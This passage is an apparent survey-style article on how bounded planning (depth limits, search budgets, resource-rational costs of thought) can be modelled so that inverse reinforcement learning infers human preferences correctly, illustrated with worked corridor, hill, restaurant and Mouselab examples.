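# Limited planning horizons and bounded search as models of human error in preference inference

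## Why an observer must ask how far a person planned

Preference inference means using people's behaviour to work out what they want. Economists do it when they estimate how much car buyers mind a tax, and social networks do it when they use a person's past clicks to choose which stories to show them. Behaviour alone is not enough to identify preferences, because people's actions also depend on how they think, so the observer has to assume something about that thinking. Observers usually assume that people choose well, apart from random mistakes.

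In tasks that take several steps, this assumption often fails. People may not look far enough ahead, may consider only a few of their options, or may decide that more thought is not worth the effort. An observer who ignores these limits will mistake a planning error for a preference, because a person who never noticed a distant opportunity behaves much like a person who did not want it.

### States, rewards and the value of an action

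Researchers usually describe a task with several steps as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the person takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s′, perhaps partly by chance. A reward function r(s, a) describes what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each state. A policy describes what the person does by giving the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward three steps away counts for γ³ of its full value. If γ is 1, delay does not matter.

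The Q-value of an action, also called its action value, is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action and then acting as well as possible:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected Q-value of the best action in the next state s′)

The definition of a Q-value is recursive, so it covers every step to the end of the task. A person who really chose by Q-values would take every future step into account.

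Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The person who supplies the behaviour is called the demonstrator. Dynamic discrete choice is a related field in econometrics, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the two together in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both fields differ from imitation learning, which learns the policy directly without inferring the reward behind it.

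Inferring a person's rewards helps predict what they will do when circumstances change. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past sales are almost no guide to what people would buy if it were lower. Economists there estimated what car owners want, then computed what the same people would do under other tax rates. Rawat and Rust use this example to show that a model of preferences can make predictions that a summary of past behaviour cannot.

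A planning horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards a planner adds up explicitly before acting. Some authors instead use "short horizon" to mean a small discount factor, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024). A discount factor shrinks distant rewards gradually, while a horizon counts rewards only up to a certain step. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) formalize this difference in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* and point out that standard IRL assumes an effectively infinite horizon.

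### The Boltzmann model

A behavioural model is the observer's assumption about how a demonstrator turns a reward function into a policy. The most common one in machine learning is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ available in state s, and β is the sensitivity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes choice as completely random when β is zero and becoming perfect as β goes to infinity. At β = 1, an action whose Q-value is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

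People have justified this formula in different ways. In the economists' reading, the demonstrator makes no mistakes. They have passing reasons that the observer cannot see, and if those reasons follow a certain statistical distribution, the choices take the Boltzmann form. Much of the IRL literature instead treats the randomness as real error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention a derivation based on limited thinking, in which the person uses energy to find out which option is best, so the model can take some account of human limits.

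The assumption also works fairly well when people know the setting well. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted a version of it to the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared on average 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the same assumption is now standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers infer a reward function from people's comparisons of AI outputs.

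The standard Boltzmann formula scatters choices around the best action, but it takes the true Q-values as its input. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that an action's probability then depends only on how good it is, not on how hard it was to find that out. An obvious good option and an equally good one that takes a long search to find get the same probability. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, address a related problem with people who are still learning a task. They keep the Boltzmann formula but use the learner's current estimates of the Q-values, which approach the true ones only over time.

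The Boltzmann model also treats each error as independent of the others. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the observer already knows that the person just wants to get to the office quickly, the model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because the four earlier errors don't affect its prediction. If the observer is instead trying to infer the reward, the model can explain the four walks only as a preference for route A.

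### A corridor with two exits

Suppose a person stands in a corridor with an exit at each end. The left exit is two steps away and worth 5 to them, and the right exit is five steps away and worth 10. Walking carries no penalty, delay does not matter, and taking either exit ends the trip, so the right exit is better.

But this person looks only three steps ahead and gives no value to anything further away. From the starting point they see 5 on the left and nothing on the right, so they usually go left. Suppose that on one trip in ten they happen to drift right. After two steps, the right exit is within three steps and the left exit no longer is, so they keep going and collect the 10. Suppose also that they learn nothing from these trips.

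In planning terms, the person is a myopic planner, whose horizon is shorter than the task requires, with a leaf value of zero. The leaf value is the planner's estimate of the value beyond the last step searched. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) also use a short horizon as a simple stand-in for limited computation. Their simulated myopic agent walks straight to the nearby rewards on a grid without detecting a larger one.

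An observer watches the trips and wants to infer R, the worth of the right exit. The observer knows the layout and that the left exit is worth 5, and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and no discounting.

Applied to single steps, the formula is no help. Walking is free and the person can turn round, so a first step to the left rules nothing out, and the two first steps have equal Q-values whatever R may be. Ziebart and colleagues apply the formula to whole plans instead, so that a plan's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. With two plans to compare, go left or go right, this gives

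P(left) / P(right) = exp(5) / exp(R) = exp(5 − R)

The observer sees the left exit chosen nine times in ten, a ratio of 9. Taking logarithms, 5 − R = ln 9, and therefore R = 5 − ln 9, or about 2.8. (Choice ratios reveal only differences in value, which is why the observer needed to know one of the two exits beforehand.)

The true figure is 10, so the observer has underestimated the right exit and ranked the two exits in the wrong order. More data would not help, because 900 left turns in 1,000 trips would give the same estimate of 2.8, with more confidence.

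Changing the sensitivity β would not correct the estimate either. With β = 0.5 the estimated value of the right exit drops to 0.6, with β = 2 it rises to 3.9, and no positive β brings it above 5. Boltzmann noise can make choices nearly random, but it cannot make a person choose the less valued exit more often than the other. Someone with β = 1 who valued the left exit at 5 and the right at 10, and knew about both, would go left about once in 150 trips. An observer who sees nine left turns in ten and allows for no other kind of error must therefore infer that the person values the right exit less than the left.

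An observer who misjudges how far a person planned has a misspecified model, meaning one that does not match the process that produced the behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe the general pattern in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. When a systematic bias keeps someone from an option they prefer, an observer whose model assumes unstructured errors may infer that they do not prefer it.

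Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent in a maze with an orange star and a blue star. The agent heads for the orange star when both are easy to find, but settles for the blue star when finding a route to the orange one takes a harder search, even though the best route is no longer than before. If the agent planned perfectly, no fixed pair of values for the stars could produce both walks, but a limit on how far it searches explains them.

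### Why predicting the person is not enough

The observer's model is accurate as a forecast. It predicts that the person will go left nine times in ten, and they do. That is enough for someone who only wants to know which door to wait at.

Acting on a reward inferred with the wrong error model can serve a person worse than imitating them. Suppose an assistant chooses the exit on the person's behalf. If it copies the person's habits, it goes left nine times in ten and earns them an average of 5.5 points a trip. If it chooses the exit with the higher inferred reward, it always goes left and earns them 5. With the right account of the person's planning, it would always go right and earn them 10.

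The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the general argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He assumed an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano regarded even this idealized problem as wide open.

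"The error model isn't an afterthought," Christiano writes, "it's the main affair." His reason is that predictive accuracy, the usual standard for a model, is not enough when an assistant is meant to outperform a human expert. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes along with everything else. That is fine for an assistant meant only to match the expert, but one meant to do better must separate the behaviour worth keeping from the mistakes, which is possible only with a model of the mistakes.

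Evans and colleagues give the more everyday example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what they value.

Christiano accepted that simple models of human error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He suspected that fully describing human imperfection would be about as hard as fully describing human behaviour.

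Even in principle, an observer cannot separate a person's reward from their way of planning using behaviour alone, without assuming something about one of them. In the corridor, a short horizon could explain the person's walk, but so could impatience or a false belief that the right exit is locked.

Models of limited planning are less ambitious than what Christiano had in mind. They describe one source of error, the effort and difficulty of thinking ahead, precisely enough for an observer to work back from a person's choices to their preferences. They come in three families. Depth-limited planners add up rewards for a certain number of steps and use a leaf value for everything beyond, as the person in the corridor does. Search-budget planners run a search that would keep improving its answer, but stop it after a set amount of work, such as a number of positions examined. Resource-rational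 planners decide how much to think by weighing the expected gain from more thought against the effort it takes. In research cited by *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), for example, people looking for shortcuts weigh the travel time saved against the mental effort of planning a way off their usual path.

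## Planners that stop looking ahead: depth limits and search budgets

An observer modeling someone like the person in the corridor has to decide how far that person looks ahead and what they assume about everything beyond that point. Either decision can change which exit the model predicts.

### The h-step value

A planner with horizon h scores an action by adding up the rewards of the next h steps and then adding a leaf value L for the state in which those steps end:

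Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of Vₕ₋₁(s′))

Vₖ(s) = the largest Qₖ(s, a) among the available actions, with V₀(s) = L(s)

This is the recursion for ordinary Q-values, except that it stops after h rounds. When nothing depends on chance, a sequence of h actions scores r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰL(sₕ). In the corridor, γ is 1.

The person starts at position 0, with the left exit at −2 and the right exit at +5. With a horizon of 3, the person considers eight sequences of left and right steps. Two begin with two left steps, reach the left exit and score 5. The other six reach no exit, so with a leaf value of zero they score 0. A first step to the left scores 5 and a first step to the right scores 0, so the person steps left.

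Some planners with a short horizon take only the first action of each plan, then drop the rest and plan again from the state they have reached, with a window that ends one step later. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan that StampyAI has republished, describes such a planner in a task of 1,000 steps. It might choose its first action based on the rewards up to step 5, its second based on the rewards up to step 6, and so on. It usually does much less computation overall than a planner that works out a complete policy, because it examines only states close to the ones it enters.

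Replanning can make a person dither. At −1 the left exit is one step away, but someone with a horizon of 3 could also step back to 0, then go left twice and still collect the 5 within three steps. Both first steps score 5, so a person who broke ties at random might linger near the exit. A small penalty for each step would prevent this, but in the corridor it is enough to assume that ties go to the shorter route.

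A depth limit can also make a person give up. Suppose a hill path has five stretches. The first two run through woods and are worth 1 each to the walker, the next two are steep and worth −3 each, and the last ends at the summit and is worth 10. The whole climb is worth 6. The walker can go home at any point without penalty. They look two stretches ahead and guess that whatever remains after that is worth 4.

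At the bottom, the walker counts 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and sets off. After one stretch, they count 1 − 3 + 4 = 2 and keep going. After two stretches, they count −3 − 3 + 4 = −2 and turn back, although the rest of the climb is still worth 4 to them. The hill and the walker's preferences have not changed. Someone who looked three stretches ahead from the same spot would have counted the 10 and gone on.

At the bottom, the walker did not foresee recalculating and changing their mind. The textbook compares this mistake with naive hyperbolic discounting, in which people are more impatient about immediate rewards than about distant ones and do not expect this to affect their later choices. Both kinds of planner revise their plans at every step and have a wrong model of their future selves.

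### Why the leaf value matters as much as the depth

The walker's guess of 4 was right for the foot of the steep section but much too low for the last stretch, where the true figure was 10. In the corridor, changing only the leaf value can reverse the person's choice. Suppose the person shrinks a distant exit's worth by a fixed factor for each step that would remain, instead of ignoring the exit, and uses the highest resulting value as the leaf value. The table shows which exit they then head for from the starting point.

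| Leaf value | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | no preference | left | left | left | right |
| Worth × 0.7 per remaining step | left | left | left | right | right |
| Worth × 0.9 per remaining step | right | right | right | right | right |

With the factor of 0.9, even a one-step planner heads for the better exit. A step to the right leaves that exit four steps away, for a value of 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. A step to the left leaves it six steps away, for a value of about 5.3, and leaves the left exit one step away, for a value of 4.5. So the person steps right, and repeating the comparison after each step leads them to the better exit.

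Jacob and colleagues use a more elaborate leaf value for simulated agents in a maze with five exits. It is a weighted average of the exits' rewards, in which an exit with reward R at distance d has weight exp(−d × R). In the corridor, this estimate is about 5 at position +2 and almost 10 at position +3. A person who looked three steps ahead and used this rule would usually go right, while the same person with a leaf value of zero goes left. Predicting what someone does therefore requires knowing how they estimate leaf values as well as how many steps ahead they plan.

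If the leaf value were always correct, the recursion would return the true Q-values at any depth. A short horizon causes errors only because the planner's estimate of the value beyond that horizon is wrong.

In Kim and colleagues' model, a neural network called a critic learns from simulated runs to estimate the rewards beyond the planning horizon. They note that an action's expected advantage over the alternatives would be the same at every depth if the critic were exact. When the critic is trained on a limited number of runs, however, depth determines how much of the action's score comes from rewards the planner has counted and how much from the critic's estimate.

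A rule of thumb can also produce its own kind of dithering. Suppose someone locks a gate between +3 and +4, and the only way round starts at a side door at 0. The person looks one step ahead, has to keep walking, and applies the factor of 0.9 to straight-line distances. At +3 they cannot go forward, so they step back to +2. From there +3 looks worth 8.1 and +1 looks worth 6.6, so they return to +3 and keep pacing between the two positions forever. With a leaf value of zero, they would have had no reason to go near the gate.

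The textbook suggests a patch for planners that look only at the near future, which is to give them artificial short-term rewards that stand in for long-term value. Suppose each step from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is some estimate of how good a state is. This is known as reward shaping. As Kim and colleagues show, almost everything cancels when these extras are added up over h steps:

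total extra reward = γʰΦ(sₕ) − Φ(s₀)

The term Φ(s₀) is the same for every plan that starts in s₀, so it cannot affect the choice. The remaining term acts as a leaf value of Φ. A person who enjoys each step towards a goal and ignores everything past the horizon therefore makes the same choices as one who takes no pleasure in the steps but senses how promising each position is. For this reason, Kim and colleagues leave the extra term out of their reward function to keep the value beyond the horizon in the critics.

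### How a cut-off differs from a discount factor

With a leaf value of zero and no discounting, a planner with a horizon of 3 gives the next three rewards a weight of 1 and all later rewards a weight of 0. A discount factor of 0.7 instead gives successive rewards weights of 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.343 and so on. Kim and colleagues prove that no discount factor can reproduce a cut-off, even if every weight is also multiplied by a constant, because geometric weights never reach zero.

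The proof applies to the rewards a planner counts explicitly, and different weights do not always lead to different choices. In the corridor, a person who could see every exit but had a discount factor of 0.7 would also go left. The right exit is three steps further away than the left one, so its reward of 10 is worth 10 × 0.7³, or about 3.4, compared with 5 for the left exit. Any discount factor below about 0.79 would lead to the same choice.

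Changing the rewards can make the two people choose differently. The discounter switches to the right exit once it is worth more than about 14.6. The person with a three-step cut-off goes left even if the right exit is worth a million, because they never look far enough ahead to see it.

A person with a cut-off and a discounter also respond differently when both rewards move further away. Suppose a reward of 5 is two steps away and a reward of 10 is three steps away. The person with the cut-off sees both and chooses the 10. If both rewards move one step further away, they see only the 5 and choose it. If both move another step away, they see neither reward and have no preference. A discounter's choice between these rewards depends only on the gap between them, which stays at one step, so with a discount factor of 0.7 they choose the 10 every time.

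Researchers often use a discount factor to represent a planning horizon, as the earlier work on multiple planning horizons did. This is convenient because most algorithms for computing Q-values already include a discount factor, and it can vary continuously, whereas a horizon must be a whole number of steps. A discount factor γ corresponds roughly to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, because its weights add up to that number. A factor of 0.9 therefore gives the same total weight as a ten-step cut-off, but about 35% of that weight falls after the tenth step.

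A discount factor also leaves out the difficulty of planning. Kim and colleagues describe it as rescaling a computation with infinite lookahead, whereas a cut-off would shorten the computation. Someone modelled with a discount factor of 0.7 may not care much about a prize at the far end of a maze, but the model still assumes that they know the quickest way to it.

There is one good argument that smooth weights can come from limited foresight. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, study people who are perfectly patient but can only imagine the future imprecisely. Each person simulates a future reward, gets a noisy estimate of its value and combines that with what they expected beforehand. The noisier the simulation, the closer the result stays to the prior expectation. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance σ², and the variance of the noise is v for each step of delay.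 Then a reward t steps away counts, on average, for

σ² / (σ² + vt) = 1 / (1 + kt), where k = v/σ²

of its true value. These people behave as if they discounted the future, although they do not mind waiting. In the corridor, anyone with k above 1 would go left. The weights fall smoothly, as a discounter's do, but they are hyperbolic and not geometric. So if foresight becomes blurred with distance and does not stop at an edge, a hard cut-off is an imperfect stand-in too.

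### Ignoring later rewards and ignoring later learning

So far the person has known where everything is. When they don't, they can be short-sighted about what they will learn as well as what they will gain. Evans and Goodman's 2015 workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, brought two kinds of "greedy" or "myopic" planner into preference inference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* describes the paper, and the textbook defines both kinds of planner.

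A reward-myopic agent takes the action that would be best if the task ended after a fixed number of steps. This is the cut-off planner with a leaf value of zero. An update-myopic agent counts all future rewards but plans as if it will stop learning from what it sees after C steps, although it actually keeps learning.

Formally, the difference lies in how the agent imagines its own future beliefs. Let b(s) be the probability it gives to the world being in state s. After an action a and an observation o, an ordinary Bayesian agent would have the belief

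b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum runs over all states s, T is the probability that the action leads from s to s′, and O is the probability of the observation if the world is then in s′. An update-myopic agent uses this formula for the first C imagined steps and leaves out the factor O after that. It can still keep track of where its own actions will have taken it, but it expects to learn nothing from looking around.

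The textbook's example is a visitor without a smartphone looking for a good restaurant in a foreign city. They know of one restaurant of quality 3. Several blocks away are two more, side by side, one of quality 5 and one of quality 0, but the visitor doesn't know which is which. On reaching a restaurant, they can tell how good it is from how busy it is inside. The example assumes that the visitor barely minds walking.

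A visitor who plans properly expects to walk over, look through both windows and eat at the better place, which is worth 5. An update-myopic visitor with a small C expects to be unable to tell the two apart even after arriving. They would have to pick one at random, which is worth 2.5 on average, so they stay with the restaurant they know and get 3.

A reward-myopic visitor might make the same choice because the two restaurants lie past their cut-off. Telling the visitor which of the two is good would separate the explanations. An update-myopic visitor would then walk straight to it, since distance hadn't put them off, but a reward-myopic visitor still wouldn't go.

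Update-myopic planning works much better in bandit problems, where a person chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Suppose a person has ten pulls and one machine always pays 1. There is a 0.3 probability that a second machine pays 3 on every pull; otherwise, it never pays. A reward-myopic person who looks one step ahead compares an expected payout of 0.9 with a certain payout of 1 and never tries the second machine. An update-myopic person with C = 1 expects to learn from the first pull. If the second machine pays, they will stay with it and collect 30. If it doesn't, they will switch to the first machine and collect 9. The expected total is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 9 = 15.3, which is more than the 10 they would get by always choosing the first machine, so they try the second.

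The restaurant problem is harder than a bandit problem because the agent must walk before it can make the useful observation. In a bandit problem, the agent can observe any machine with one pull, so even an agent that expects to learn from only one more step can recognize the value of that observation. The textbook adds that the most extreme reward-myopic agent can also do well on bandits if its choices are noisy, because the noise makes it try machines it would never otherwise choose.

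### Limits on search instead of depth

A depth limit assumes that the person considers everything within a certain number of steps. Real searches may follow some options further than others, and the work needed to look three steps ahead depends on how many options there are at each step. Models with a search budget limit the work directly.

Breadth-first search is the closest to a depth limit. It examines every position one step away, then every position two steps away, and so on. Jacob and colleagues use a truncated version for their mazes in which the budget is the number of steps, so it is equivalent to a depth limit. If the budget counted the positions examined instead, it would be a different model.

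Suppose the person in the corridor can examine ten positions and has a leaf value of zero. The search reaches the right exit at the seventh position it examines, so they go right. If two broom cupboards are added at every position between the exits, the search examines those too, and its ten positions cover only what lies within two steps of the start. It finds the left exit but misses the right one, so the person goes left, even though both exits are as far away as before. A person with a five-step depth limit would have gone right both times, so the error that a position budget adds comes from irrelevant options. The effect grows quickly with the number of options. About 1,000 sequences are enough to look ten steps ahead when each step offers two choices, but only three steps ahead when each offers ten.

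Best-first search uses its budget on the positions that look most promising. Its best-known version, A*, ranks each position by f, the distance travelled to reach it plus an estimate of the distance left to the goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) adds two kinds of randomness to this search. The first affects which position is examined next. Standard A* always takes the one with the lowest f, while this version picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(−f/T), where a higher T means more noise. With T = 1, a position whose f is 2 higher than another's is about one-seventh as likely to be examined next.

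The size of the budget is random too. The planner may falter after each position, and it stops searching after faltering r times. If the chance of faltering is 0.05 and r is 2, the budget averages 38 positions, and the most likely values are around 19. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose this distribution because very long plans take a lot of computation and very short ones are unhelpful, so both should be rare.

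When the budget runs out, the planner follows the route to the last position it selected. It searches again only when it gets there or when something unexpected happens, so it can persist with a bad plan for several moves.

In one example, a player wants a blue gem behind locked doors and has to turn back to pick up the key for the second door. In another, the player uses up their first key to get closer to the gem, without realizing they need to collect two other keys, and can no longer reach the gem.

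Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast their planner with earlier myopic models that assign zero reward to everything past the horizon. The only reward in these games is the gem at the end, so a myopic model would predict that the player wanders aimlessly until the gem is within the horizon. But the player is clearly heading for the gem and making mistakes on the way.

This objection applies more to the leaf value of zero than to the depth limit. A depth-limited planner whose leaf value rose as the gem came closer would also head for it, and might also waste the key. Unlike a depth limit, a search budget means that the same person in the same position may plan well on one occasion and badly on the next, and that a bad search leads to a run of connected mistakes.

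Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of a move by simulating what might happen after it. It averages the results for each move, then simulates moves more often if they have done well or if it has rarely tried them. Jacob and colleagues use it to model chess players, treating the length of the search as the budget. The workshop paper by Evans and Goodman also included agents that plan by Monte Carlo simulation, according to the Future of Life Institute.

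A Monte Carlo planner that runs few simulations can miss a threat only a couple of moves away. Suppose a chess move wins a pawn unless the opponent finds the one reply in ten that wins the player's queen. If the first five simulations pick replies at random, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them includes that reply, and the move looks safe. A player who checked every line two moves deep, counting their own move and the reply, would always see the danger. The Monte Carlo planner can miss it even though it may have followed some other line for twenty moves. More simulations make the mistake rarer, because the search has more chances to find the reply and concentrates on it once found.

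Pruning means dropping a line of thought before reaching its end. Kim and colleagues cite research in which large losses could stop people from searching further along a branch. Suppose a path brings a loss of 3 on its first step and a gain of 10 on its second. Anyone who looks two steps ahead will take it. A person who drops every plan containing a loss of 3 or more won't take it, even if they can plan ten steps ahead along a path with no losses. A depth limit can't explain why someone finds a distant reward but misses a larger one two steps away.

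### What speaks for each choice

The main advantage of a depth limit is that an observer can work out exactly what it predicts, as in the corridor. It makes most sense when each step offers a similar number of options. Kim and colleagues report that in large-scale route prediction, inverse reinforcement learning predicted routes at least as well with a ten-step horizon as with an infinite one. This supports a cut-off as an efficient model, but it does not show that drivers think ten steps ahead.

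The observer also has to decide what counts as a step. In the highway driving task that Kim and colleagues study, each step lasts 0.2 seconds, so a depth of 12 covers 2.4 seconds. In their pedestrian task, waiting takes 0.1 seconds and moving takes 0.4, so the same depth can cover different lengths of time depending on the actions taken.

A discount factor is a reasonable choice when the observer needs to use existing algorithms or thinks the person gives rewards gradually less weight the further away they are, but it is a poor choice when the question is whether the person knew about a distant reward at all. Update-myopic planning is worth including when people have to explore, especially when they must go somewhere before they can learn anything.

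Best-first search suits tasks with a definite goal, things to collect on the way and mistakes that cannot be undone. Monte Carlo search suits games with too many continuations to check, and pruning suits tasks in which a good outcome comes after a loss. All three require more assumptions than a depth limit. The best-first model requires an estimate of distance, a noise level and two numbers for the budget, and the observer can adjust any of them to account for a mistake that had some other cause.

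The amount of computation matters too, because an observer has to run the planner for every combination of reward and limit under consideration. Breadth-first search and Monte Carlo tree search are anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give a usable answer. Jacob and colleagues use this property when they infer budgets from behaviour. For a given reward function, a single run up to the largest budget also shows what a person with any smaller budget would have done.

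## Planners that weigh the cost of thinking

A planner with a depth limit or a search budget stops at the same point whether it is choosing a cup of coffee or a house. A resource-rational planner weighs the benefit of more thought against its cost, so it looks further ahead when buying the house. An observer who uses this model tries to infer a person's cost of thinking instead of the number of steps they plan, as in the earlier models.

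The idea of weighing the cost of thinking is older than inverse reinforcement learning. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon argued that theories of choice should describe people with limited knowledge and computing power, who may settle for the first option that is good enough. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with its own cost and value. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) turned this trade-off into a method for psychology in *Resource-rational analysis*. Researchers using the method assume that people make good use of limited mental resources, then work out how such people would think. Benthall and Lujan (2026) write in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* that recent proposals for aligning AI systems with people have taken up the idea because people have limited cognitive abilities.

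### Thinking as a decision problem

A planner that can choose whether to keep thinking faces a second, meta-level decision problem, which has the same parts as a Markov decision process. Its states are the planner's possible beliefs, b. Its actions are to run one of the available computations, c, or to stop thinking and act. Each computation subtracts k(c) from the planner's reward and may change its beliefs from b to b′.

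When the planner stops, it carries out whichever plan looks best at that point. Call the expected reward of that plan U(b). The planner's objective is the expected reward of the plan it ends up with, minus the cost of all the computations made on the way. The most it can expect to achieve from b is therefore

V(b) = the larger of U(b) and the highest value, over all computations c, of [expected V(b′) − k(c)]

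The value of a computation is the improvement it offers over acting immediately:

VOC(b, c) = expected V(b′) − k(c) − U(b)

The stopping rule is to act as soon as no computation has a value above zero, so thinking is worthwhile only if it might change the plan. If the right exit in the corridor is worth at most 4, working out its exact value would waste effort, because the person would take the 5 on the left anyway.

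### The corridor with a price on thought

Suppose the person knows the left exit is worth 5 and thinks the right exit is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. They can work out which is true in three computations, each of which subtracts 1 from their payoff, but only the third gives the answer. If they don't do this, they will find out only by taking the right exit, which ends the trip.

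Without checking, the person would go left and get 5, because the right exit is worth only 4 on average. If they checked first, they would get 10 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6, an average of 7. Checking therefore gains them 2 on average but costs 3, so they go left without checking.

Now suppose the right exit might be worth 100. Its expected value is 40, so the person goes right. Checking could still save them a wasted trip, but that is worth only 0.6 × 5 = 3, which exactly offsets the effort of checking.

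A person with a fixed horizon of three steps and a leaf value of zero would have gone left both times. An observer fitting a fixed-horizon model to the resource-rational person would infer a horizon of at most four steps in the first corridor and at least five in the second, even though the person's way of deciding had not changed.

The amount of thinking can also change with the stakes. If both exits in the first corridor were worth ten times as much, the person would be choosing between a certain 50 and a 0.4 chance of 100. Checking would then raise their expected reward by 0.4 × 50 = 20, still at a cost of 3, so they would check.

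This changes what an observer can conclude from a left turn. In the original corridor, the Boltzmann observer concluded that the right exit was worth less than 5. An observer who knows this person's beliefs and the cost of checking can conclude only that the possible prize is worth no more than 12.5, the point at which going right becomes as good as going left. This avoids ranking the exits wrongly, but the prize could still be worth 2 or 12 to the person.

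Working out V(b) exactly can take a lot of computation, so Russell and Wefald proposed a shortcut, the myopic value of computation. It evaluates each computation as if the planner had to act immediately afterwards, which means replacing V(b′) with U(b′). "Myopic" here refers to ignoring later computations, not to how far down the corridor the person can see.

The myopic shortcut can go wrong when several computations are useful only together. Suppose each of the three computations costs 0.5. Checking then costs 1.5 in total and gains 2, so the person should check. But the first computation reveals nothing by itself, so its myopic value is −0.5, and a person who used the shortcut would never start.

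### Making people pay to look ahead

An observer can usually see what people do but not what they considered first. The Mouselab task addresses this by making people click to find out what lies ahead. The original version used one-off gambles, while a later version, Mouselab-MDP, has several steps. *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People’s Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) describes the later version in detail.

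Participants guide a spider through a web to one of its outer edges, gaining or losing game money at each place it visits. The amounts are hidden at first, but participants can click on any place to reveal its amount for a fee of 1 game dollar. They cannot click once the spider moves, so their clicks show what they looked at, in what order, and when they chose to stop.

In Felso's main version, the spider takes three steps. The amounts are −4, −2, 2 or 4 at the first step, −8, −4, 4 or 8 at the second, and −48, −24, 24 or 48 at the third, all equally likely. Before the first click, every route is worth zero on average. Half the time, a click on an outer place reveals a gain of 24 or 48. The participant can head for a gain or avoid a loss, so the click gains them (24 + 48)/4 = 18 on average, for a fee of 1. A click next to the starting point gains only (2 + 4)/4 = 1.5. Good planners therefore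 start at the outside. Of the 122 people who completed this version, 74 mostly started there in the second half of the experiment. Others started near the spider or did not click at all.

Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020) asked whether planning could be more costly for some people than for others. They used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns a probability to each possible reward function and updates these probabilities based on behaviour. The experimenter set the amounts of money, so the only unknown part of the reward function is the cost of thinking.

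Felso's fullest model has five such costs, each with its own weight:

- a depth cost, which rises with the number of steps to the place inspected
- an effort cost, which is the same for every click
- a distance cost for moving the mouse
- a cost for inspecting a place before any place that leads to it
- a cost for inspecting a place before any place that follows it

For a given set of weights, the model computes the myopic value of every available click and converts these values into probabilities with a Boltzmann formula that includes stopping as an option. The likelihood of a participant's behaviour is the product of the probabilities of all their clicks and decisions to stop. Felso repeated this calculation for all 31,104 combinations of six values for each weight and four levels of randomness, and took the most probable combination as each participant's estimate.

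The weights are harder to interpret than their names suggest. Suppose someone's only cost besides the fee is a depth cost of w per step. Their first click is worth 17 − 3w at the outer edge and 0.5 − w next to the start. As w rises, the nearby click stops being worthwhile at w = 0.5, and the distant one only at about w = 5.7. This person would go from inspecting distant places to inspecting nothing, without ever preferring nearby ones. The model needs some randomness or other costs to produce someone who inspects only nearby places.

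To test the method on real people, Felso added planning costs for 335 participants by making them wait after each click. In one condition, they had to wait 7 seconds after inspecting a first-step place, 12 after a second-step place and 17 after a third-step place. Felso could tell from the inferred weights whether the added depth cost was high or low with a balanced accuracy of 70%, but the accuracy for the added effort cost was only 51%, where guessing would give 50%. The poor result for effort may not be due entirely to the method, because people with larger effort delays did not click noticeably less than people with smaller ones.

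### Paying for information instead of steps

Another approach puts a price on information. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, call their version inverse bounded rational control. The person starts with default behaviour, such as a habit or a clinical guideline, and pays to depart from it. The cost is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

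cost = α × Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / P₀(a))

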